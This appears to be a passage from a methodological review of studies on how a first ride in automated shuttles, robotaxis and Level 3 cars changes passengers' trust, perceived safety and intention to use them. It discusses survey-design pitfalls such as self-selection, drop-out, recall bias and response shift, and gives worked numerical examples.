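| Is easy to understand how to use | 5.27 | 5.95 | 0.68 (0.51 to 0.85) |
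| I would use it if available | 5.81 | 5.93 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.30) |

People who had ridden in the minibus found it clearly easier to understand and somewhat safer than those who had not, but the two groups hardly differed in their intention to use such vehicles. Intention was already close to the top of the scale among non-riders, so it had little room to rise.

Bernhard and colleagues conclude that one trip was enough to resolve people's concerns. The two groups had similar ages and proportions of women, but everyone in the second group had chosen to board, while the first may have included passers-by who never did. People who couldn't work out how the minibus operated may have been more likely to walk past it, so the riders may have found it easier to understand even before their trip. Only the second questionnaire asked how often people used public transport, so the researchers couldn't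 check whether the groups differed in this. Questioning people in the queue would have given a better "before" group.

Bernhard and colleagues found no sign that the coefficient for ease of use differed between riders and non-riders when they tested for a difference within one regression (0.02, p = 0.44). They still suggest that ease matters before a first trip and less afterwards, as it did for the office workers in the 2003 UTAUT study. Ease predicted intention across both groups (coefficient 0.28) but did not significantly predict willingness to use EMMA among riders (0.06). These two results are not directly comparable, because the regressions had different outcomes and the second contained more predictors, including how pleasant the trip had been.

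The pleasantness of the trip was the second most important predictor of willingness to use EMMA, after a combined measure of usefulness and safety. Riders rated the trip 6.32 out of 7 for pleasantness, even though most thought the minibus was too slow. Bernhard and colleagues warn that free rides, favourable local news and the novelty of a prototype probably made people more forgiving.

### One questionnaire and a remembered expectation: CAVForth

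In many trials, researchers question passengers only once. For *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure* (2019), Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues questioned 125 people who had ridden in automated vehicles on a large clinic site in Berlin. Such a study can describe passengers' opinions but has no earlier scores to compare them with.

Fonzone and colleagues tried to make up for this on CAVForth, the full-sized Scottish bus project. They collected 490 questionnaires from passengers at the end of their journeys in the first two months of service, with a response rate of 80 percent. They asked passengers to rate, from very low to very high, what they had expected of the technology "before you had a chance to experience it". They also asked how the experience compared, and 61.7 percent said it was better than expected, while fewer than 6 percent said it was worse. The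 researchers had considered giving passengers a form before boarding, but feared that a longer survey would put people off and might draw their attention to things they would otherwise not notice.

Whether passengers say a ride was "better than expected" depends on what they expected, so the answer does not measure how much their opinion of the bus improved. In Fonzone and colleagues' statistical model, people who recalled high expectations were about 23 percentage points less likely to say that the ride had exceeded them, but more likely to recommend the service. An operator could therefore raise the 61.7 percent who said the ride was better than expected by promising less, but might end up with fewer recommendations. Satisfaction with the smoothness of the ride is probably more useful to an operator, since passengers who were satisfied with it were 30 percentage points more likely to say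 that the bus had exceeded their expectations.

Passengers' memories may also be wrong. Someone who has just enjoyed the ride may remember being more sceptical than he was, because that makes a better story, or may believe he was confident all along. Researchers can't tell these errors from real expectations using the questionnaire. One advantage of recall is that passengers make both judgements at the same moment, with the same idea of what "high" means.

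The researchers also did not know exactly what each passenger had experienced. The safety driver drove some parts of the route by hand and took over in heavy rain or when bus lanes were closed. The survey team had no precise record of when this happened, so some passengers may have been rating a human's driving. About 15 percent of passengers were not on their first trip.

The CAVForth data do not show how much a ride changes people's willingness to use a bus without any staff. Before the service began, 20.2 percent of 450 bus users in a separate survey were willing to ride one. On board, 35.7 percent of 420 passengers said they probably or definitely would. The ride may account for some of this 15.5-point difference, but 83 percent of the passengers had come to try out the technology and were probably more willing from the start. Fonzone and colleagues make the same point and recommend asking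 the same passengers before and after the ride.

### Measuring during the ride

Questionnaires before and after a ride miss what happens in between. A passenger who is frightened for ten seconds at a junction and calm for the next half hour may report a calm ride. Researchers can ask for ratings along the way, and the stages in an interview guide from *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) are sensible times to ask: hailing the car, being picked up, travelling and being dropped off. For a continuous record, passengers can hold a joystick or handset and move it as their comfort changes. Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's invehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*, found that few studies had used such devices, mainly to record trust and comfort.

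Ratings are much easier to interpret alongside a log of events. In the shuttle study *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023), a research assistant on board recorded the weather and counted the emergency brakings. A log should also include interventions, such as an operator taking control or a passenger pressing a stop button. In *How Testing Impacts Willingness to Use and Share Autonomous Shuttles with Strangers* (Aasvik, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2024), the shuttle switched to manual control five times per round on average.

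The study with the braking counts asked about safety before the ride and comfort after it, so subtracting one answer from the other would not measure a change in either. Some people also answered the "before" questions during the first few minutes of the ride, when they had already felt the shuttle move.

Wearable sensors and cameras can record gaze, pupil size, heart rate, sweating and electrical activity in the brain without requiring passengers to answer questions, but these signals rarely have a single meaning. In their review, Bhide and colleagues cite Karjanto's team, who found that passengers' heart rates were higher during a simulated automated ride than at rest, and Beggiato's team, who found that heart rates fell during discomfort, perhaps because the body was preparing to act. Pupils also respond to light, and heat and humidity can affect skin conductance, a measure of sweating.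 Pascale and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, had to discard their heart-rate data because the wristwatches did not measure consistently.

Palatinus, Volosin and colleagues (2022) addressed some of these problems in *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* by driving 38 volunteers in the same vehicle under human and automated control. Brain recordings suggested less positive feelings during automated driving, but no difference in arousal. Comparing the two conditions is more informative than a single recording, although volunteers in a safe test area may react differently from commuters in traffic.

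Physiological calm is also different from acceptance. According to *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* (2026), Prencipe and colleagues used a headset to record passengers' brain activity on a real shuttle. The recordings showed attention, relaxation and no elevated stress, but in interviews the passengers still preferred to have an operator on board. Sensors therefore can't replace questions, and are most useful for finding the moments that researchers should ask about.

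### How scores can change for other reasons

Self-selection raises trust scores in almost every trial, because people who dislike the idea of automated vehicles stay away. When the same people answer before and after a ride, its effect on the change in scores is harder to predict. Enthusiasts may be easily pleased, but their scores may also start too near the top of the scale to rise much. When different people answer before and after, self-selection will usually exaggerate the benefit of riding, as it may have done in Mainz and in the CAVForth comparison on unstaffed buses.

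Passengers' wish to please the researchers also pushes scores up, probably more after the ride than before it. By then the researchers have given them a free trip, and in Guangzhou had also sat in the car with the participant for 40 minutes. Kırcaburun (2026), in *Vibe coding with preservice teachers*, describes a similar problem with generative AI. Students' intention to use it in teaching rose after a four-week course, but the researcher was also their instructor and could not rule out that they answered as they thought they should. In a vehicle trial, researchers can let passengers answer on their own phones after the staff have left, and tell them that criticism is useful.

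Regression to the mean occurs when researchers choose people for extreme scores. A very low score usually reflects both low trust and some bad luck on the day, such as a bad mood or a misread question, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat itself. If two measurements have the same spread and correlate at *r*, and the average of the whole population is *m*, then without any ride:

*expected second score* = *m* + *r* × (*first score* − *m*)

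Suppose the population average is 4.5 and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.7. If an operator invites only sceptics, whose first scores average 3.0, their second scores should average 4.5 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 3.45, a rise of 0.45 even without a ride. If the operator invites only enthusiasts, their scores should fall for the same reason. Wang and colleagues did not choose participants by their trust scores, so regression to the mean probably explains little of their 0.74. It would become a problem if someone split the 30 participants by first score and reported that the most sceptical had gained the most.

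Answering a questionnaire before the ride can change the answers passengers give afterward, and the direction of the change is uncertain. A passenger who has just answered six questions about safety may watch the brakes more closely and lose confidence. Another may remember ticking 5 and tick 5 again to be consistent, which hides a real change in opinion. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the first questionnaire to a random half of the passengers and comparing the two halves' answers after the ride.

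Drop-out usually makes the results look better, because people who had a bad ride have less reason to answer again. Suppose 100 people average 4.5 before riding, and only the 50 most trusting answer again, averaging 5.0 both times. Comparing 4.5 with 5.0 shows a rise of half a point, although the average among those who answered twice did not change. Researchers should therefore calculate the change only for people who answered both times, and check whether those who left had different first scores. Kırcaburun could not make that check because the study kept no records of the 28 students, out of 187, who missed one of the two questionnaires, mostly through absence.

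A smaller sample after the ride does not always mean that people dropped out. Fonzone and colleagues list a Norwegian shuttle study with 117 respondents before use and 25 after. But Mouratidis and Cobeña Serrano (2021), in *Autonomous buses*, describe their data as coming from "two independent studies", so the 25 were probably not the people left from the original 117. If so, comparing the two groups raises the same problem as in Mainz, with far fewer people.

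### A group that rides later

A comparison group can rule out several of these explanations at once. Researchers recruit people who want to ride, choose half at random to ride now, and ask the others to wait. Both groups answer the same questionnaire at the same two times, and the waiting group rides after answering it the second time. The figures below are invented.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire | Change |
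|---|---|---|---|
| Rode between the two | 4.2 | 4.9 | +0.7 |
| Waited | 4.2 | 4.5 | +0.3 |
| Difference in change | | | +0.4 |

The waiting group's score rose by 0.3 even though its members had not ridden. They may have read good news about robotaxis, thought more about the subject after the first questionnaire, or joined the study when they were unusually suspicious. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, these influences should have affected the riders about equally, so the researchers subtract 0.3 from the riders' 0.7 and attribute the remaining 0.4 to the ride. Without the waiting group, they would have reported an effect of 0.7. There was no waiting group in Guangzhou, so we can't tell how much of the 0.74 to subtract.

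Comparing riders with people waiting requires a much larger sample, because subtracting one group's change from the other's combines the uncertainty in both. If people's changes varied about as much as the Guangzhou interval implies, 30 riders and 30 people waiting would give a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.95 around an effect of 0.4. Researchers would need about 115 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that size.

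A waiting group does not solve every problem. By the second questionnaire, only the riders have received a free trip, so only they have a reason to be grateful. The wording must also stay the same in both groups. If riders answer "I felt safe" while the others still answer "I would feel safe", the difference between the groups partly reflects the wording.

A second questionnaire a few minutes after the ride can't show whether the effect lasts. That requires a panel surveyed several times, for example before the ride, straight after it, a month later and six months later. Panels can also show whether people begin to judge the service by different criteria. *Temporal patterns of user acceptance and recommendation of the automated buses* examines this question by comparing adopters with non-adopters over time. But drop-out accumulates, so if 15 percent of the remaining respondents leave at each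 of three follow-ups, only 61 percent are left at the end.

Researchers can also survey a whole area instead of passengers. Aasvik and colleagues surveyed 922 people at the start of a year-long shuttle pilot in Ski, a small city near Oslo, and 608 at the end. The shuttle had only 573 passengers during the year, partly because of pandemic restrictions, so the survey reflects living near a pilot more than riding in the shuttle.

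### When riders use the scale differently

Riding may change what people mean by their answers. Before a first ride, a passenger might rate the vehicle 6 out of 7 for safety because she expects it to drive like a nervous learner and thinks that is good enough. After the ride, she knows how smooth automated driving can be and might give that same learner-like driving a 4. If she rates her actual ride 6, her score stays the same even though her opinion of the vehicle has improved. People's standards can also fall, which makes scores rise more than opinions have improved.

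Health researchers have studied this problem for years, because patients often judge their symptoms differently after an illness or treatment. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, call a change in people's internal standards recalibration. They detect it with the factor model that acceptance researchers already use, with one term added. The average answer to an item is:

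*M* = *τ* + *λκ*

Here *κ* is the group's average on the underlying belief, such as trust, and *λ* is the item's loading. The new term is the intercept, *τ*, which is the average answer when *κ* is zero. With 1 for the first measurement and 2 for the second, the observed change splits into three parts:

*M*₂ − *M*₁ = *λ*₁(*κ*₂ − *κ*₁) + (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁) + (*λ*₂ − *λ*₁)*κ*₂

The change in answers to an item about trust has three parts. The first is real change in trust. The second is recalibration, where people with the same level of trust now give a higher or lower answer. The third comes from a change in how closely the item is related to trust.

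As an invented example, suppose the average answer to "I would feel safe" rises from 4.0 to 4.9. Researchers set average trust at the first measurement to zero and estimate that it rises to 0.5, while the loading rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and the intercept from 4.0 to 4.3. Of the 0.9-point rise in the average answer, real change accounts for 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 points, recalibration for 0.3, and the stronger loading for 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Simply subtracting the averages would therefore overstate the real change by 0.4 points.

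A questionnaire has measurement invariance when its items work the same way both times. To test for it, researchers first find a factor model that fits both measurements, then require equal loadings and intercepts and check whether the fit becomes clearly worse. If it does, they look for the items responsible, let the loadings or intercepts of those items differ, and estimate the change in the belief again. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* explains that equal loadings and intercepts, known as strong invariance, are the minimum for a meaningful comparison of averages. Researchers often skip the test and compare the averages directly, according to *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (2026).

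Recalibration can be small. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* reports a shift of 0.14 standard deviations in patients' ratings of their vitality after a heart procedure. A shift of that size would matter little if trust changed a lot, but it could account for much of a small change. Adding a waiting group does not remove the problem, because only the people who rode have new experience to recalibrate with. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* therefore tested whether each shift in the trials occurred in the treated patients, the control patients or both.

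The test also misses a shift that affects every item equally, because it finds shifted items by comparing them with items that have not shifted. If riding made people more generous on every item by the same amount, the model would count the whole shift as real change. The test needs more than one item, so researchers could not run it on the single-item Mainz measures of ease and intention even if the same people had answered twice. Kırcaburun ran the test but could not establish full invariance, and so reported changes in observed scores without claiming that the underlying beliefs had changed by the same amount.

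Wang and colleagues could hardly have used this test in Guangzhou, because thirty people are too few for it to be reliable. Even with several hundred passengers, their four reworded items would have been hard to interpret. A shift in the intercept of "I felt safe" could mean that passengers had changed their standards, or only that they were answering a different question.

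## What a first ride changes and what it leaves alone

Few ride studies can rule out all of these influences, but in these studies people usually trust automated vehicles more after a first ride and rate them as more useful and easier to use. Their intention to use one changes much less. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, had 300 students ride as passengers in a Level 3 car. Trust, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use rose after the ride, but intention to use self-driving vehicles did not.

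Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, measured more outcomes in a much smaller sample of 30 people who had never driven a Level 3 car. Participants drove a Mercedes EQS with Drive Pilot, the first series-production Level 3 system approved for German roads. Drive Pilot can drive the car only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h, and behind another vehicle. Participants watched a two-minute video about the system, answered questions on acceptance and trust, drove the car, and answered the same questions again. The "before" scores therefore already include any effect of the video. On average, participants switched the system on about five times, and it drove for about three minutes at a time.

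*Ride experience in automated minibuses* (Öztürker, de Almeida Correia and van Arem, 2024) describes a study of an automated shuttle with a top speed of 16 km/h on a 3.1 km route between a railway station and a business campus in Helmond, the Netherlands. Of the 112 participants, 45 answered online questionnaires both before and after their ride. Nearly half of the 45 had a professional interest in automated driving, and 40 percent had already ridden in an automated shuttle elsewhere.

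The table shows the change in average scores on 7-point scales, with no waiting group whose change could be subtracted. The 95 percent intervals for the German drivers are calculated from the published means and test statistics, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. Each Helmond figure comes from a single statement, such as "A ride on a self-driving bus saves time" for usefulness.

| Outcome | Schwindt-Drews and colleagues, 30 drivers | Xu and colleagues, 300 passengers | Öztürker and colleagues, 45 passengers |
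|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.28 (0.86 to 1.70) | Rose | – |
| Perceived safety | +0.27 (−0.07 to 0.61) | Measured only after the ride | +0.26 n.s. |
| Usefulness | +2.29 (1.74 to 2.84) | Rose | −0.05 n.s. |
| Ease of use | +0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) | Rose | −0.11 n.s. |
| Attitude or liking | +0.12 (−0.38 to 0.62) | – | −0.05 n.s. |
| Intention to use | +0.43 (0.00 to 0.86) | No rise | +0.33 n.s. |

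In the study by Schwindt-Drews and colleagues, trust probably changed more than intention. The formula in their paper gives effect sizes of about 1.5 for trust and 0.5 for intention. The paper reports 1.13 and 1.15, but those numbers match the standard deviations of the individual changes, so they are probably a mistake.

The German drivers' rating of usefulness rose more than any other, from 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, to 6.29. Many of them probably had no firm opinion until they had driven the car. In interviews, 28 of the 30 called the system practical or comfortable, but participants also found it too restrictive for regular use because its speed was low and it switched off well before roadworks. The Helmond passengers' view of whether a shuttle saves time hardly changed, probably because theirs travelled at only 16 km/h.

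### Trust in the vehicle and in the person on board

Trust rises more reliably than any other outcome. It rose in both Level 3 studies and among the robotaxi passengers in Guangzhou. Mistrust, which the questionnaire measures separately, fell from 2.55 to 2.03 among the German drivers.

People seem to change their view of the vehicle they have just experienced more than their view of machines in general. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset on trust and comfort in automated vehicles, includes answers from 28 people about their general propensity to trust automated systems. The average was 3.24 before the study and 3.37 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average rating of their own familiarity with such systems fell slightly, from 2.46 to 2.14. That may also be chance, or they may have realised how little they had known.

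More trust is not always an improvement when the person may have to take over the driving. After the drive, the German participants rated using their eyes as less important for controlling the car (5.23, down from 6.23), and two of them tried to change their seating position while the system was driving. Some also let go of the steering wheel when only Level 2 assistance was on, until the car warned them. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues couldn't tell whether these drivers overestimated the system or confused the two modes. Nine participants had the opposite problem and felt unable to stop monitoring the car.

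Shuttle passengers have nothing to monitor, but some of their trust may be in the onboard operator rather than the vehicle. In *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, a four-week study at the University of Utah, the operator spent more time talking with riders than doing anything else and tried to build their trust. A ride in a robotaxi without an operator on board may therefore raise trust less.

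### Perceived safety and the North Carolina figures

Perceived safety rose by about a quarter of a point in both Germany and Helmond, too little to rule out chance in such small samples. All 30 participants in Germany said in interviews that they had felt safe during the drive, although ten needed a short time to get used to it.

*Survey Data from Automated Shuttle Pilot in North Carolina* (US Department of Transportation, 2026) reports that before riding, 14.2 percent of respondents strongly agreed that automated vehicles were safe, and afterwards 34.8 percent did. The 204 responses come from the analysis in *Exploring factors influencing user Re-ride intentions in shared autonomous shuttle vehicles* (Sheykhfard, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2025).

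Riders gave both answers after the ride, in one online questionnaire. The public data file, Town of Cary's *CASSI in Cary's Bond Park Rider Survey*, includes the two sentences they completed, "BEFORE riding the shuttle, I felt that driverless vehicles are" and then a matching one beginning with "AFTER". The 14.2 percent therefore describes what people remembered thinking. Because the questions appeared together, a rider who had enjoyed the trip could easily show it by marking the earlier opinion lower. The options ran from "very safe" to "very unsafe", so the people USDOT describes as strongly agreeing had chosen "very safe".

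USDOT's figures almost certainly combine two pilots, although USDOT describes only one, a 13-week pilot in a park in the town of Cary in 2023. NCDOT's *CASSI in Cary's Bond Park* (2023), the state transportation department's report on that pilot, gives results for 145 riders. The same shuttle then ran on a university campus, where the survey reached 59 riders, according to NCDOT's *CASSI at UNC Charlotte* (2024). The two surveys add up to USDOT's sample of 204, and pooling them also reproduces its figures of 82.3 percent for supporting more shuttles and 77.9 percent for riding again.

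The full set of answers from Cary looks less dramatic than the top category alone:

| Driverless vehicles are... | Recalled opinion before riding | Opinion after riding |
|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 20 | 50 |
| Safe | 67 | 66 |
| Neither (no opinion) | 43 | 22 |
| Unsafe | 13 | 5 |
| Very unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The number who chose "very safe" more than doubled, while the share who chose "safe" or "very safe" rose from 60 to 80 percent. The average rose from 3.62 to 4.08 on a 5-point scale. About half as many riders were neutral after the ride as remembered having no opinion before it, which fits the German drivers' move away from the midpoint on usefulness. 79 percent of these riders had come to the park to try the shuttle, so few of them can have been strongly opposed to it.

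*Autonomous Shuttles in the Public Eye* (Kalambay, Novat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 145 responses to model how people come to support more shuttles. In the model, an initial belief that the shuttle is safe makes a rider more likely to find it safe afterwards (a coefficient of 1.363), and that later judgement raises support (0.643). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the initial belief an indirect effect on support of about 0.88. The model assumes that the "before" opinion came first, but riders reported both opinions at the same time. People who like the shuttle now may wrongly remember having always thought it safe.

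### Which beliefs go with intention

A ride may also change which beliefs predict people's intention to use automated vehicles. In Xu and colleagues' study, usefulness and trust predicted intention both before and after the ride, but ease of use predicted it only afterwards. The 2003 UTAUT study found the opposite pattern among office workers, whose intention was predicted by ease of use at first but soon no longer was.

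The two results may be compatible. The office workers had just been trained on the software when they first rated it. The students had to rate the ease of using a vehicle they had never been in, so many of them were probably guessing, which would weaken the correlation between their ratings and their intentions. After the ride, their ratings of both usefulness and ease of use correlated more strongly with their intentions. If this explanation is right, the correlation for ease of use might weaken again once passengers are used to the vehicle, but the students answered only twice, so the study could not test this.

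Ease of use does not always matter after a ride, either. Its coefficient was about zero in Trikala, and Classen, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers*, found no significant effect among 104 Florida drivers with an average age of 74. The drivers rode a shuttle for ten minutes around a deserted bus depot and used a driving simulator. Their intention to use automated vehicles was higher if they were more optimistic about technology in general (0.247) and saw fewer barriers to using the vehicles (−0.504 for barriers). Neither age nor a test of cognition predicted intention, and how difficult they found driving explained only about 6 percent of the differences in it. The items on barriers and intention come from the same questionnaire, so a shared answering style probably accounts for some of the larger coefficient.

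*Explaining acceptance and acceptability of connected automated vehicles* (Post, Ünal and colleagues, 2025) examined which attributes of a vehicle mattered to 46 people before and after they experienced one in a simulator. Safety was more strongly related to acceptability before the drive than to acceptance after it. Driving pleasure and practical benefits were more strongly related to acceptance. An operator might conclude that advertising should stress safety to newcomers and convenience to people who have already ridden.

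That conclusion may be premature, because the outcome measure changed along with the timing. Post and colleagues measured acceptability as a general evaluation of the vehicles and acceptance as willingness to use them. A person can approve of a car because it is safe and still want to use it only if it suits her journeys. She would show the same shift from safety to practical benefits even if she answered both questions on the same day without a ride. Asking both questions at both times would separate the effect of the ride from the effect of the question.

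### Why intention moves less

Sample size probably doesn't explain the lack of a rise among Xu and colleagues' students. If 300 people answer twice, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average rise as small as 0.16 standard deviations of the individual changes. With 30 people, the rise has to be about three times as large for the same chance of detection.

The German drivers' intention rose, but the increase was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers tested nine acceptance scales. A strict correction for nine tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The changes in usefulness, ease of use and facilitating conditions would still be significant, but the change in intention would not.

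Intention changes less partly because it starts high among people who volunteer for a ride. The German drivers averaged 5.60 out of 7 before they set off. But their rating of ease of use started almost as high, at 5.57, and still rose by 0.72, so a high starting point can't be the whole explanation.

The intention questions are also often about a different vehicle from the one people have just ridden in. The students in Xu and colleagues' study rode in a Level 3 car and then stated their intention to use fully automated Level 5 vehicles. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021), in *Does a Test Ride Influence Attitude towards Autonomous Vehicles?*, gave 27 people a test ride in a Level 2 car and asked about their intention to adopt automated vehicles if these were readily available on the market. A pleasant ride in today's car is weak evidence about whether a future one will be affordable or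 suit someone's daily trips.

The acceptance models predict a small change in intention. In the Berlin shuttle study, the coefficient linking trust to intention was 0.18. The German drivers' trust rose by about 1.2 pre-ride standard deviations. If the Berlin coefficient were causal and applied to these drivers, that rise would increase their intention by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 points on the 7-point scale. A large rise in trust after a free ride therefore gives an operator little reason to expect a similar rise in bookings.

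These studies also help little in predicting whose opinions a ride will change. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues found no significant effect of general attitudes to technology, but most of their participants already liked technology. Feys and colleagues correlated two such attitudes, trust in technology and anxiety about it, with 15 measures of people's views on automated vehicles. Only two of the 30 correlations were larger than 0.38, roughly the threshold for significance with 27 people, and chance would produce one or two.

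### Choices and willingness to pay

Ride studies seldom measure willingness to pay directly. Even the Guangzhou "willingness to pay" scale was mostly about use. In each question of a stated-choice experiment, the respondent picks one of several ways to make the same trip, given their times and prices. Researchers infer willingness to pay from these choices.

Öztürker and colleagues asked their participants six such questions before the ride and six after it. The options were a car, a bicycle, an ordinary bus, a "regular" automated minibus with a fixed route and timetable, and a "flexible" one that collects passengers at their door. The analysis gives each option a score, *V*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

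*V* = *β*₁ × travel time + *β*₂ × fare + other terms

*P*(option *i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*V*) over all options

A negative *β* means that people are less likely to choose an option when it takes longer or costs more. For the flexible minibus, *β* was −0.0889 per minute and −0.626 per euro, in a model that used the same values before and after the ride. Dividing the first by the second shows that participants would pay about 14 cents to save a minute, or about €8.50 an hour, compared with about €14.70 an hour for the ordinary bus. They apparently minded time in the flexible minibus less than time on a bus, although none had ever used a flexible service on this route, since the Helmond shuttle followed a fixed route.

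Participants' choices about the regular minibus seemed to change after the ride. Before it, an extra 50 cents on the fare nearly halved the odds that they would choose the minibus over another option. Afterward, the fare no longer had a significant effect, but travel time, waiting and walking did. Each extra minute of waiting lowered the odds by about a tenth. Öztürker and colleagues suggest that the ride made people more aware of the inconvenience of waiting and walking.

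This is weaker evidence than a reader might assume from the word "significant", because the effects may hardly have changed in size between the two rounds and the model's 59 parameters were estimated from the answers of 45 people. Setting a fare based on these results would be unwise.

Participants' ratings changed significantly after the ride, at the 5 percent level, on only one of the 13 statements about automated minibuses. They objected less to riding backwards. With 13 independent tests, chance would produce at least one such result about half the time. Öztürker and colleagues checked measurement invariance, which few ride studies do, and found equal loadings and intercepts in the two rounds. However, the underlying factor model fitted poorly on one common index (0.14 before the ride and 0.12 after, where values above 0.10 usually count as poor).

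The ride also shifted participants' preference from an operator who supervised the minibus remotely to a steward on board, perhaps because they had seen how often the technology still needed help. CAVForth passengers seemed more open to an unstaffed bus than people surveyed beforehand, but the two groups were made up of different people, so the Helmond result deserves at least as much weight despite its small sample.

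### Rides that braked hard, ran slowly or failed

Most rides in published studies went well, so they don't show how people react to a bad one. The best exceptions come from shuttles. In the Cary shuttle survey, riders who had felt unsafe could explain why, and nine of the 20 substantive comments mentioned hard or jerky stops. One rider wrote of possible whiplash. Even so, 92 percent of all riders said they had a good experience, and only seven of 145 called driverless vehicles unsafe afterwards. Jerky braking in a slow vehicle with an attendant seems to annoy many passengers without convincing them that the technology is dangerous.

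Service was worse on the Charlotte campus. The shuttle often lost contact with the traffic signals, and NCDOT reports that it sometimes braked sharply at green lights. Only 56 percent of riders thought it arrived within a reasonable time, compared with 78 percent in Cary. But subtracting the Cary answers from the combined figures implies that the share of Charlotte riders who chose "very safe" rose from about 15 to 36 percent, almost the same rise as in Cary.

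Support for the service differed much more. In Charlotte 69 percent wanted more driverless shuttles, compared with 88 percent in Cary. In Charlotte 69 percent would ride again, compared with 81 percent in Cary, but this smaller gap could be chance because Charlotte had only 59 respondents. Most Charlotte riders wanted to get somewhere and had conventional buses as an alternative, while most Cary riders were there for fun. A slow shuttle is a nuisance to a student late for class but may not bother a family on an outing. USDOT reports that timeliness and efficiency most strongly predicted whether people intended to ride again in the combined data. Punctuality may therefore matter more than a further rise in perceived safety for a service people depend on.

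The Helmond choices are consistent with this. After the ride, people with jobs were less likely than others to choose either kind of automated minibus, which Öztürker and colleagues attribute to time pressure and the shuttle's low speed. Before the ride, participants with a professional interest tended to avoid the car option unless they had already ridden in an automated minibus. The researchers suspect that those who had were disappointed by how little the technology had progressed.

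At the University of Utah, riders' trust grew with repeated rides, but unexpected emergency stops undermined it. Drivers may react differently to milder failures. The German system sometimes switched off or would not start, showing a message such as "Road section unsuitable" that participants didn't understand, yet average trust still rose. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues conclude that these events did no harm, but they did not compare participants who experienced the events with those who didn't, so trust might have risen further without them.

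Complete failures rarely appear in the data. In Helmond, ice stopped the shuttle during the second week, and software faults cancelled rides on several other days. People whose rides are cancelled can't fill in a questionnaire about them, although they may have learned more about the service's reliability than those who rode. Researchers could send them the second questionnaire anyway and analyse their answers separately.

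### Simulators compared with roads

A simulator lets researchers give everyone the same drive and change one thing at a time. Post and colleagues used one to compare light and complex traffic. Perceived safety and trustworthiness rose after the drive, but traffic complexity did not affect either of these or acceptance. Trust also rose in the road studies. Traffic complexity may still matter at a real junction, where, unlike in a simulator, people can get hurt.

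The sizes of simulator and road effects are hard to compare across studies that use different vehicles and questions, so it is more informative to give the same people both experiences. Hartwich and other researchers did this in a 2019 study, which Öztürker and colleagues describe. Trust and acceptance rose after a simulator drive, and younger drivers' scores then stayed level after test rides in a BMW i3 that controlled only its own speed. First contact of any kind may produce most of the change, with a real car adding little, but a car with such limited automation is a modest test of this idea.

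The Florida study can't separate the effect of the shuttle from that of the simulator, because Classen and colleagues repeated their questionnaire only at the final visit, after participants had experienced both. Repeating it between the two experiences as well would have shown how much each contributed. The questionnaire does give consistent results, with an agreement coefficient of 0.93 out of 1 for intention when 84 people answered it twice.

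### How long the change lasts

Most of these results describe opinions on the day of the ride or soon after. The German drivers answered as soon as they had finished, after about 15 minutes of automated driving. They expected regular use to increase their trust and let them relax more, but nobody has checked whether it does. The Utah study covered four weeks, and a panel of bus users in Stockholm ran longer.

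Öztürker and colleagues cite research on electric cars to suggest how longer use can change people's views. In one three-month trial, people changed their preferences about driving range, top speed, fuel cost and where to charge the car, all of which they had to deal with every week. A first shuttle ride doesn't give passengers a comparable chance to learn whether the service is reliable on workdays and in bad weather. Operators could cheaply learn something about the effect of longer use by sending the same passengers three or four of the original questions a month later and asking how often they have ridden since.

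## Checking stated intention against recorded use

Researchers can easily check passengers' stated intentions by asking them a month later how often they have ridden, but this only compares one self-report with another. Records of use, such as tickets, bookings or trip counts, provide a stricter test, but researchers have rarely applied it to automated vehicles. The best evidence on the intention-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they do, therefore comes from studies of software use and from psychology.

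### Evidence from software and psychology

Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) reviewed 79 empirical studies in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*. Intention was likely to correlate with actual use, but perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use were less likely to do so. The researchers counted how many studies found each relationship, so their review indicates how often intention correlates with use but not how strongly.

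Some of these studies measured use from computer records and others asked people about it, so their results are not equivalent. Davis's original TAM paper reported two studies, each covering two programs, and pooled the results within each study. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with self-reported use in the first study and at 0.85 with predicted use in the second. Both figures compare one set of questionnaire answers with another, and predicted use is really an intention. The 2003 UTAUT study used system logs, but the 2012 test of UTAUT2 relied on self-reports, so the 52 percent of variance that UTAUT2 explained was in reported rather than recorded use.

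*Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use* (Jeyaraj, 2021) combined the findings of 113 studies. Some had found that intention influences use, and others had found that it doesn't. The studies differed in their respondents, countries and technologies, and in whether use was voluntary, but Jeyaraj found no significant differences in results across the design characteristics tested. A researcher therefore can't explain a weak result just by pointing to an unusual sample or setting.

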